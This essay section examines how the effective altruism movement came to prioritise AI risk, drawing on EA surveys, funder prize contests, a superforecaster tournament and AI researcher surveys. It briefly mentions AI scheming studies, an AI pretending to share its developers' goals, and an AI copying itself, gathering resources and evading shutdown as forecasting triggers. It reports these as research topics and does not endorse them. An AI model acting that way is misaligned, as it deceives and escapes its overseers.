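Bigger changes would win larger prizes. The fund's staff would judge the entries, relying partly on people they trusted to point out the good ones. As a check, a panel of superforecasters would look for entries that deserved a prize but had not received one. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake.

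Readers of the announcement found gaps in the rules. Someone who persuaded the fund that another cause deserved the money more would win nothing, even though the choice between causes was the decision at stake. There was also no prize for showing that the problem was harder or easier to solve than the fund thought. A tenfold change in the expected cost of a solution would matter as much to a grantmaker as cutting the 15% to 1.5%, and one reader thought such a change would be much easier to argue for. Another worried that entrants would attack arguments the fund didn't hold, and that the fund would then take their failure as proof that it was right.

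These objections help explain why Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the community's ways of producing knowledge. A funder can invite disagreement about the answer while still choosing the question. FTX collapsed before the December deadline, so the Future Fund never judged its own openness to disagreement. Beckstead said the prizes would very probably go unpaid and advised entrants to save their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy.

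That contest opened in March 2023 and received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, names six winners, who shared $225,000:

- Two essays won $50,000 each. One argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other denied that human evolution gives any reason to expect an AI's abilities to leap ahead of its good behaviour.
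- Two won $37,500 each. One put the chance that an AI would pretend to share its developers' goals below 1% by default, and the other estimated the risk of an AI takeover from comparable past events.
- Two won $25,000 each. One argued that an AI trained to imitate people would probably not threaten human survival, and the other recalculated the risk to allow for uncertainty in the estimates behind it.

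A reader asked how the contest had affected Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft, who organised it, replied that the entries had not collectively moved the judges "a ton". He said the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own position, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical about the risk than the judges.

Both accounts can explain this result. If the challenges were weak, open-minded judges should not have changed their minds much, and several readers did think the essay on markets was obviously flawed because investors had barely considered the possibility of such AI. But judges whose employer was already committed to AI safety might also have resisted good arguments. The announcement doesn't include each judge's estimates from before and after reading the entries, which would have helped distinguish the two accounts. AI's rapid progress since 2023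 supports the judges only on the timing of such AI.

Open Philanthropy also awarded the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament on existential risks, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future work. These payments are hard to reconcile with the claim that the funder punishes disagreement. A possible reply is that the institute expresses its disagreement in probabilities, and "Doing EA Better" says the movement has always welcomed that kind of criticism.

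### Distance from universities

AI safety researchers have built many of their own institutions outside universities, which limits how often outsiders check their work. Transformer published an article on this insularity soon after its main funder, Open Philanthropy, became Coefficient Giving.

The researchers had practical reasons for working outside universities. Until recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal. Universities cannot afford the computing power needed to train the most advanced models. Peer review is also slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, likened to three years in other fields. Many researchers therefore post their findings on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment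 Forum, where knowledgeable readers respond within days. Even people who work on alignment professionally must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum.

Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at ordinary machine-learning conferences. Some said they didn't know how to write such papers, and others said they were too busy. Another answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

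The clearest complaints about the downsides of this influence concern mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model produces its answers by studying its internal parts. Language-processing researchers told the publication Transformer that newcomers to the subject often reinvent existing methods because they pay little attention to mainstream research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes that enthusiasm to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a few people's preferences have influenced what a large share of a young field works on.

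Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to succeed and read too much into what the animals did. Safety researchers who already expect AI to go rogue might make the same mistake, especially because a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers. The researchers who drew the comparison take scheming seriously and want better experiments.

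Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the narrowness affects people's basic picture of AI. He objects to the assumption, which he says "approaches dogma", that any sufficiently capable system must resemble an animal, with a single viewpoint and a drive to survive. Evolution gave animals those traits, and AI systems have a different history. A reader of Transformer adds that specialists who mostly talk to each other never learn to explain the danger to anyone else.

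Insularity may have led members to worry about AI, but the worry also partly caused the insularity. People who worried about AI in the 2000s had few academic colleagues willing to discuss it, so they talked to each other. Academics are becoming more willing to discuss it. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and most recent conference papers on it have no visible link to the movement's organisations.

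The narrowness may last longer inside the movement. One member with several years' experience of the field says that many of the movement's AI safety people see almost everything in terms of a coming superintelligence, largely because the subject attracts people who already feel the danger strongly. In this account, those people become senior, set research agendas and fund work that fits their view, and newcomers then adopt it.

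## Whether members changed or were selected: what surveys show

The movement could have become more worried about AI without anyone in it changing their mind. People who already feared AI, many of them readers of LessWrong, would have found a movement that took them seriously and later offered them jobs. They would have stayed and become its organisers and researchers. People who joined to fund malaria nets would have found the conferences and job boards increasingly focused on AI, and many would have left.

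Surveys provide some evidence for each step. In 2014, 39% of respondents to the EA Survey, the movement's main survey of its members, had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source. LessWrong members were still much keener on AI than other respondents in 2019, according to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*.

The movement's choice of causes also affects who joins and how they feel about it later. *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports on about 600 members who answered extra questions in the winter of 2023–24. Almost a third thought they probably would not have got involved if the movement had neglected the causes they cared about most at the time, though 57% thought they probably would have. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, which covers the same winter, 39% of respondents said they had become less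 engaged over the past year, and 29% said they had become more engaged. Among those who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the movement, 16% called its heavy focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism a very important reason.

Recruitment through LessWrong cannot by itself explain why AI's average rating kept rising, because by 2024 fewer than one respondent in ten had first heard of the movement there. Over the same decade, the share who first heard of it through 80,000 Hours grew from 3–5% to almost 16%, and in 2019 people who had come in that way had about 1.9 times the odds of prioritising AI. People already inclined to prioritise AI may simply have started arriving through 80,000 Hours instead of LessWrong. But anyone who arrives through 80,000 Hours has probably read its case for AI, so persuasion may have begun before they joined. Moss, who oversees the surveys, says his team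 is studying whether appeals based on effective altruism and appeals based on AI recruit different people.

### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2024

Members have answered the EA Survey every year or two since 2014. Rethink Charity ran it at first, and Rethink Priorities runs it now. Anyone can take part. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024), which announced the latest survey, invited everybody at all engaged with the community, "however loosely". Nobody has a complete list of members to check the answers against, and the organisers suspect that less involved people are less likely to respond.

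Respondents rate each cause from 1 (it should get no resources) to 5 (it should be the top priority). Since 2019 they have also rated their own engagement on a five-point scale, and analysts usually count the top two levels as highly engaged.

In 2019, global poverty was still the most popular single cause. But when respondents had to choose one broad area, 41% chose the long-term future, which includes AI, making it the most common answer. Rethink Charity estimated that LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of giving AI the top rating compared with otherwise similar non-members (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). At those odds, if 20% of the non-members gave AI the top rating, about 38% of the LessWrong members would have done so.

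The models behind such estimates included respondents' groups, route into the movement, gender, politics and diet, among other factors, but explained only 2–11% of the variation in how people rated the causes. This makes it hard to argue that LessWrong, or any other single group, accounts for members' views. It does not rule out selection, because the models did not include people's views on AI before they joined.

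In the later surveys, respondents' cause priorities differed clearly by how engaged they were. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024. For 2022, the table shows how many respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, such as AI and biosecurity, or only to near-term ones, such as global poverty and mental health. For 2024, it shows how respondents would divide the movement's resources.

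| Measure | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: put only longtermist causes first | 47% | 26% |
| 2022: put only near-term causes first | 13% | 31% |
| 2024: resources for longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 2024: resources for near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

According to Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, engagement was by far the strongest predictor of priorities in 2024. Even so, the highly engaged gave more than half of the resources to near-term causes, once farm animals and other animals are included. Across the whole sample, about 70% rated AI as a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty. (The average shares that Ballan reports for the whole sample add up to 106%, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the exact levels.)

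A survey that reaches mostly one kind of member can give a misleading picture of the whole membership. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* concluded that active members thought AI less promising than global health or animal welfare. Moss replied that respondents in larger samples rated AI almost as highly as global poverty on average, and that this average hid strong support for longtermist causes among highly engaged members.

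The engagement scale may exaggerate the split. A reader of the 2022 results argued that the movement equates engagement with working directly on a problem, so a doctor or accountant who gives generously to global health will count as less engaged than an equally committed AI researcher. The 2024 answers are consistent with this, as 42% of the highly engaged worked full time on a cause they considered impactful, compared with 12% of the rest. Moss agreed that engagement is different from commitment, but pointed out that people who had taken Giving What We Can's 10% pledge also leaned towards longtermist causes, which he found surprising.

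### Why one survey fits both accounts

Suppose 1,000 people join the movement, and a survey reaches all of them a few years later. By then 355 have become highly engaged, and 180 of those (51%) put AI first. Only 120 of the other 645 (19%) do. That gap is larger than any in the real surveys, and two very different histories could have produced it.

In the first case, 300 of the 1,000 favoured AI from the start and nobody changed their mind. Those 300 found more to do in the movement, so 60% of them became highly engaged, compared with 25% of the other 700.

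In the second case, only 186 people favoured AI when they joined. Views about AI had no effect on who became engaged, so 35.5% of AI supporters and 35.5% of everyone else did. That made 66 engaged AI supporters and 289 engaged people with other priorities. Later, 114 of the 289 came to favour AI.

| | Nobody changed | Many changed |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured AI on joining | 300 | 186 |
| AI supporters who became highly engaged | 180 of 300 | 66 of 186 |
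| Others who became highly engaged | 175 of 700 | 289 of 814 |
| Engaged people who converted to AI | 0 | 114 |
| **Survey result: highly engaged who favour AI** | 180 of 355 | 180 of 355 |
| **Survey result: others who favour AI** | 120 of 645 | 120 of 645 |

Both histories produce the same survey results, as would many mixtures of the two. A bigger sample or adjustments for age or gender would not help distinguish them. To do that, an analyst needs to know what the same people thought when they joined. Even that would not show whether the 114 converts in the second history weighed the arguments or adopted their friends' view.

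Highly engaged people made up 44% of respondents in 2019 and 55% in 2022, which would have raised support for AI even if views had not changed among either highly engaged or less engaged respondents. But using the 2022 percentages for each group, this shift would have added only about two points to the share of respondents who put only longtermist causes first. Elsey and Moss also show that AI's rating rose within both groups over those years. The growing share of highly engaged respondents therefore explains little of the rise, though each group may have been made up of different people by 2022.

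### People who answered twice

*Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) provides the most direct evidence. Hurford and Barnett used encrypted email addresses to match 184 people who answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys, then compared each person's ratings between the two years. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Rating | Raised it | Lowered it | Net change |
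|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a top or near-top priority | 36 (19.6%) | 7 (3.8%) | +29 |
| AI as the top priority | 24 (13.0%) | 13 (7.1%) | +11 |
| Poverty as a top or near-top priority | 9 (4.9%) | 17 (9.2%) | −8 |
| Poverty as the top priority | 11 (6.0%) | 35 (19.0%) | −24 |

Selection cannot explain these changes, because both sets of answers came from the same people. Careless answering cannot easily explain the first row either, since it should produce about as many moves up as down. If each of the 43 people who moved had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 7 would occur about once in 100,000 tries.

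The change was limited, however. More than three-quarters of the 184 respondents did not switch between rating AI a leading priority and rating it a lesser one. Most of those who lowered their rating of poverty moved it from the top rating to the one below. The drop in the number who gave poverty one of the top two ratings was smaller and could be due to chance. Other work on the far future also had a net gain of 14 people, while politics lost 13.

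These 184 were also the people most likely to have changed their views as the movement did. They took the survey again two years later using the same email address, which only about 16% of those who gave an address in 2015 did. Someone who disliked the growing interest in AI had less reason to fill it in again. Opinion among all the 2015 respondents may therefore have shifted less. Those two years also included Open Philanthropy's first large commitments to AI safety, Karnofsky's public change of mind, and rapid progress in AI, so the figures cannot separate persuasion from institutional influence.

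Hurford and Barnett also compared newcomers with veterans. In 2017, people who had learned about the movement by 2013 split roughly evenly on whether AI was a leading priority, while those who came later were less supportive. If newcomers who were already worried about AI had been driving the trend, the later arrivals should have been more supportive. They thought the pattern suggested that exposure to the movement makes people more favourable to AI as a priority. But the veterans may have differed from the start, a possibility Hurford and Barnett raised about views on poverty. This is quite plausible for AI, since so many early members came from LessWrong.

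### What members remember

In 2019, Rethink Charity asked a much larger group, 1,944 people, to recall whether they had prioritised a different cause when they first got involved, and 42% said they had. Of those who had changed, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 11% from climate change, the next most common starting point. More than half (54%) had moved to the long-term future.

About 41 of every 100 respondents chose the long-term future as their one area. Just over half of them, about 22 people, said they had changed cause since joining, and the other 18 or so said they had not. If these memories are roughly right, the movement's longtermists can't all be explained by people changing their minds after joining, or by people arriving with that priority. By contrast, 84% of the people who chose global poverty said they had never changed cause.

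The survey did not ask people which cause they had switched to, so Rethink Charity inferred it from their other answers. The long-term future also includes causes other than AI. Among people who had started with poverty or animal welfare and later changed, AI was the most common new top priority, but most had switched to other causes.

Memory could bias the 42% in either direction. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which would hide some changes. But effective altruists admire people who change their minds in response to evidence, so some may report a change of mind when they had only a vague early interest in poverty. Highly engaged members were more likely to report having switched, which fits the idea that involvement changes people's views, but they also had more reason to remember and retell the switch.

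The largest gap is that only people still involved in 2019 were asked the question. The figures leave out anyone who, for example, joined to fight poverty, rejected the case for AI and left in 2017. Omitting people whose views stayed the same makes the share of members who changed look higher.

### Who leaves

Nobody knows exactly how many people leave. Matching email addresses from one survey to the next gives a retention rate of about 27%, but *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* notes that this method counts anyone who changes address as a departure. Another method compares the number of people who answered an early survey with the number in a later survey who say they had joined by the time of the early one. It suggests that about 60% stay for four or five years, but assumes that similar people answered both surveys.

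Losses on this scale could change the movement's priorities considerably, even if no member changed their mind. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 members favour AI, and that 600 members remain after five years. If those 600 include 240 of the AI supporters but only 360 of the other 700 members, the share favouring AI rises from 30% to 40%.

Whether AI supporters stay longer is less certain. *More empirical data on 'value drift'* compares several estimates of drop-out and reports lower rates among more engaged people. Highly engaged people also rate AI higher, so their lower drop-out rate alone should shift the remaining membership somewhat towards AI. Sleegers (2023), in *EA Survey 2022*, found that people who favoured longtermist causes over near-term ones were more likely to expect to stay. The correlation was 0.29, so cause preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's expectations.

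That link was much weaker in 2024. People who rated AI as the top priority were hardly more likely to expect to stay than people who gave it a middling rating. Support for building the movement was much more clearly linked to expecting to stay, and support for climate work was linked to expecting to leave. Rethink Priorities looked at each cause separately that year, whereas the 2022 figure compared two groups of causes, so the results are not strictly comparable. The people most put off by AI may also have already left by 2024.

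All of these are intentions stated by people who had not left. In 2024, 86% of respondents thought they were likely to remain involved for another three years, which looks optimistic beside the 60% estimate, even allowing for the estimate's longer period. Asking former members what they prioritised when they joined and when they left would be more useful than asking current members another question, but former members are hard to find and have little reason to reply.

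### AI's rating after the FTX money vanished

One version of the institutional account holds that members come to favour whichever cause has the most funding. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a rough test of this version. If members' views followed funding closely, their support for AI as a cause should have fallen once the Future Fund's money was gone.

Instead its rating rose between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. Animal welfare was the only other cause to gain. Grant totals for those years are incomplete, but they suggest that funding fell for both longtermist work and animal welfare. Biosecurity, another of the Future Fund's priorities, lost support. Support also fell for the general claim that effects on the very long-term future matter most, but only by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

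This pattern fits a reaction to events in AI better than it fits the influence of money or a general enthusiasm for longtermism. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while members were still answering that year's survey, and much stronger models followed before the next survey. Members could notice these releases whether or not they had received a grant or accepted longtermism.

Money could still have had a slower effect. Open Philanthropy remained the largest funder throughout, and the courses, fellowships and jobs it had paid for did not disappear when FTX collapsed. In the discussion of Elsey and Moss's results, one reader pointed out that global health was still rated highest even though most of the money for building the movement went to longtermist work. Moss doubted that anyone could correct the ratings by simply adjusting for the money. He expected each extra dollar to add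 less influence than the last, and guessed that much of the pressure towards longtermist causes came from the support of the movement's elite, which is partly separate from funding. If he is right, losing one donor would not have reduced that pressure much, and the test provides little evidence about deference.

Selection could also have produced the rise. Nearly 40% fewer people rated the causes in 2024 than in 2022. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* shows that people who favoured longtermist causes were less concerned about the FTX crisis, so supporters of global health may have been more likely to leave because of it. The overall averages for 2024 imply that about 57% of respondents were highly engaged, close to the 55% of 2022, so the missing respondents were not simply the less engaged ones. But supporters of global health could have left in similar proportions from both the highly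 engaged and the less engaged groups.

The 2024 survey is the latest with published results, and Rethink Priorities planned the next full one for 2026. Rethink Priorities may already have the data to settle whether members changed their views of AI or were selected for them. Its researchers have linked the answers of about 700 people across the 2022 and 2024 surveys to find out why fewer respondents described themselves as left-wing. They found that left-wing members had often moved to the centre-left, and were about as likely as centrists to answer again. The published report on cause prioritization compares only the averages for each year. Comparing those 700 people's ratings of AI in the two years would show how much of the rise came from members who changed their minds.

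## Whether people outside the movement reach the same view of AI

Better surveys may eventually settle how members came to prioritise AI, but an outsider would learn more about the danger if people with no ties to effective altruism agreed with them. People without such ties are hard to find because the movement has spent over a decade explaining AI risk to researchers, forecasters and journalists.

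### Five advisers or one

Suppose a reader thinks a claim about AI has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears five advisers endorse it. Each adviser is twice as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false, so each independent endorsement should double the odds. If the advisers reached their views separately, the odds double five times, to 32 to 9, and the reader should now give the claim a 78% chance. If four of the advisers are repeating what the fifth told them, the odds double only once, to 2 to 9, which is an 18% chance.

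Most real groups fall in between, and the earlier formula for people with correlated errors, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), covers them. For 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, it gives 100 ÷ 20.8, so the hundred count as about five independent people. Consulting more members of the group barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which here is 5. One extra adviser whose errors are unrelated to the group's would add about five times as much as a million more members.

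*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews conducted in 2023 and early 2024 with 17 AI safety researchers. When asked what mistakes their field had made, they often said it had been too insular and hadn't thought independently enough. However, they disagreed with each other more than the interviewer had expected. Seven broadly accepted the standard story, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

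### When it matters where a belief came from

A defender of the movement can reply that none of this bears on whether AI is dangerous. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of calling a belief false because of where it came from. Even if someone fears AI only because a funder paid for their course, AI may still be dangerous.

This reply works when the reader can check the argument. Critics found the weak number in Ajeya Cotra's forecast by reading her report, and they would have found it just as easily if an AI company had paid for the work. Anyone can also redo the comparison between AI safety and bed nets with different inputs.

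The reply is much weaker when the reader can't do the checking. Few people can judge how likely a future AI system is to resist shutdown, so they have to rely on what others tell them. The origin of an adviser's belief then affects how much weight the advice deserves. If an adviser would have called AI dangerous whatever the facts were, the advice is not evidence either way and shouldn't change the reader's estimate. In the example above, a reader who discovered that all five advisers were like this should go back to 10%, rather than drop to zero, which would be the genetic fallacy.

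Where an argument comes from can also matter to a reader who can check every step of it. If a funder pays for fifty careful papers on how AI might go wrong and none on why it might not, the reader may find all fifty sound and still have seen only the arguments for one side.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) advises scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it. That scepticism should apply equally to both sides of the debate about AI. A safety researcher's salary may depend on donors who fear AI, and an engineer may own shares that would lose value if customers and regulators came to fear it.

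### A tournament between specialists and forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared people with varying ties to the movement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters. Thirty-two of the specialists worked on AI, and the rest on nuclear war, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. About 500 people had applied, and the organisers picked the specialists by reviewing applicants' backgrounds.

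Participants forecast the chance of various disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with many smaller events, and debated their answers in writing online. The organisers could pay for accuracy on the short-term questions, but not for a correct prediction of extinction. For the distant questions, they therefore also asked participants to predict the other groups' answers and rewarded them for getting close.

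The table gives the typical forecasts for 2100, which Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The first three rows use forecasts from specialists in the relevant field, and the fourth uses forecasts from all the specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
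|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The specialists gave higher numbers than the superforecasters on only some questions. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long record, at about 0.004%. They were also fairly close on when advanced AI would arrive, with the specialists saying 2046 and the superforecasters 2060. They disagreed much more about what would follow. For example, the AI specialists saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters put it at 2–3%.

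About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to the tournament's report, as quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The superforecasters, who had far fewer ties to the movement, put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times lower, as the institutional account would predict. But the specialists also knew more about the subject, and many had chosen to work on it. In the previous year, 44% of them had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk, against 11% of the superforecasters. Having been to one meetup is also a very loose tie to the movement.

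Even the lower, sceptical forecast is just above 0.3%, the level at which AI safety is as good a use of money as bed nets on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, counting only people alive today. A donor who shared those assumptions could accept that forecast and still choose AI safety.

The exact percentages may depend on how the question was worded, though. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as "1 in so many" instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because specialists already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still change the estimates enormously.

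### Four months of argument

The tournament also tested whether the two groups could persuade each other. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, though the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would ever prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

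Participants gave more ordinary explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considers the dropout rate a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, though he doubts that those who left would have changed theirs much.

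The institute then tried a more intensive format with 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject but barely converged, although Karger thinks that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments.

They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. The best one they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. The sceptics said their estimate would rise to 1% if an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, but they put the chance of that happening by 2030 at about 1%.

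The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

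These results count against a simple version of the persuasion account. Intelligent people can study the case for AI risk closely and still reject its urgency, so members must be convinced partly by something besides the arguments, such as their prior view of how fragile the world is. In the larger tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war.

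### Whose forecasts came true

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 questions were about AI's performance on difficult tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
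| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. For example, the specialists expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost about $65 million, while the superforecasters expected $35 million, and the actual cost was higher than either. That the specialists underestimated the technology itself makes it harder to dismiss them as alarmists.

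Across all 38 questions, though, the specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Specialists were further off about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. The specialists may have expected every technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

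The institute also found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the specialists' better record on AI tests doesn't support their 3% estimate for extinction. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

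### What AI researchers think

Superforecasters are good at forecasting, but most don't work on AI. AI researchers know the technology, and most have no obvious link to effective altruism. The two largest recent surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict on how worried researchers are, mainly because the surveys' questions differed.

AI Impacts, a research group with links to the AI safety community, has run a series of surveys since 2016. Greaves and MacAskill took their 5% figure from the first survey. For the 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues. It paid respondents and avoided mentioning risk in the invitation. According to its *FAQ*, 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%.

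Respondents to the survey estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Different respondents saw slightly different versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for most versions and 10% for one. The mean for the most general version was 16.2%, because some people gave very high answers.

Critics object to the survey's questions and say its respondents may not be representative. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. If many sceptics declined too, the median estimate would be too high.

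AI Impacts can answer part of this objection well. It asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and only about 10% called the subject a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%, so committed believers in AI risk cannot have produced the headline figure. But someone who has barely considered a question may write 5% just to mean "unlikely", and the experiment with odds suggests that the same person might have given a far smaller number in another format.

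In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take a survey. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories, rather than asking for probabilities.

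Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were each named more often than either. 87% thought the benefits of AI as a whole outweighed or balanced its risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a correction to the focus on extinction. It shows that few researchers share the movement's priorities, but it is consistent with the 5% from AI Impacts, because a researcher can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Each team's result fits its outlook, since AI Impacts studies existential risk and the London team thinks policymakers should concentrate on harms the public already cares about. Both teams published their questions, so readers can judge the wording.

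### Whether knowing the arguments makes researchers worry

In a much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted, how well they knew AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name.

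The people who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. Among those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 41% thought we could always just switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

The correlations were weak, however, and people who were already worried may read more about AI safety. The sample included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge that also paid for the survey. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could account for much of the pattern. Their inclusion might also explain why AI Impacts, with a far larger sample, found the same median among people who had hardly thought about the subject.

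Field also ran a small experiment in which participants rated the same statements before and after reading one of four texts, chosen at random. One text was by Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who had helped change Holden Karnofsky's mind, and another was an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of an argument that takes most people much longer to absorb, and only 87 people got past this stage.

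The large surveys predate the AI systems of 2026, and researchers may have become more worried since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. Researchers could want that because they worry about job losses or misuse, so the survey does not directly measure whether they believe AI could cause human extinction.

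Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the risk was already around 50% before the event began. The table compares this estimate with those of other groups, although the questions and dates differ.

| Group | Median estimate of the risk from AI |
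|---|---|
| Audience before the Harvard event, 2026 | About 50% |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | 25% by 2100 |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 5% |
| AI specialists in the forecasting tournament, 2022 | 3% by 2100, extinction only |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100, extinction only |

### Prominent scientists

The best-known scientists who fear AI did not come from effective altruism. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's Turing Award, had spent decades developing the technology before they warned about it. It was hard for them to admit that their life's work might be dangerous, which makes their warnings more credible. The idea that AI is dangerous is also much older than the movement. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines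 to take control at some stage.

Hinton and Bengio do have some ties to the movement. Both signed a 2023 statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The center had received money from Open Philanthropy. Bengio later founded a safety nonprofit, LawZero, whose first donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. These ties came after long careers elsewhere and don't explain why either man became worried, but the movement's money has helped their warnings reach more people.

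Citing only the famous scientists who agree would also be misleading. Yann LeCun has similar expertise to Hinton and Bengio and shared the Turing Award with them, but Field notes that he puts the risk at effectively zero.

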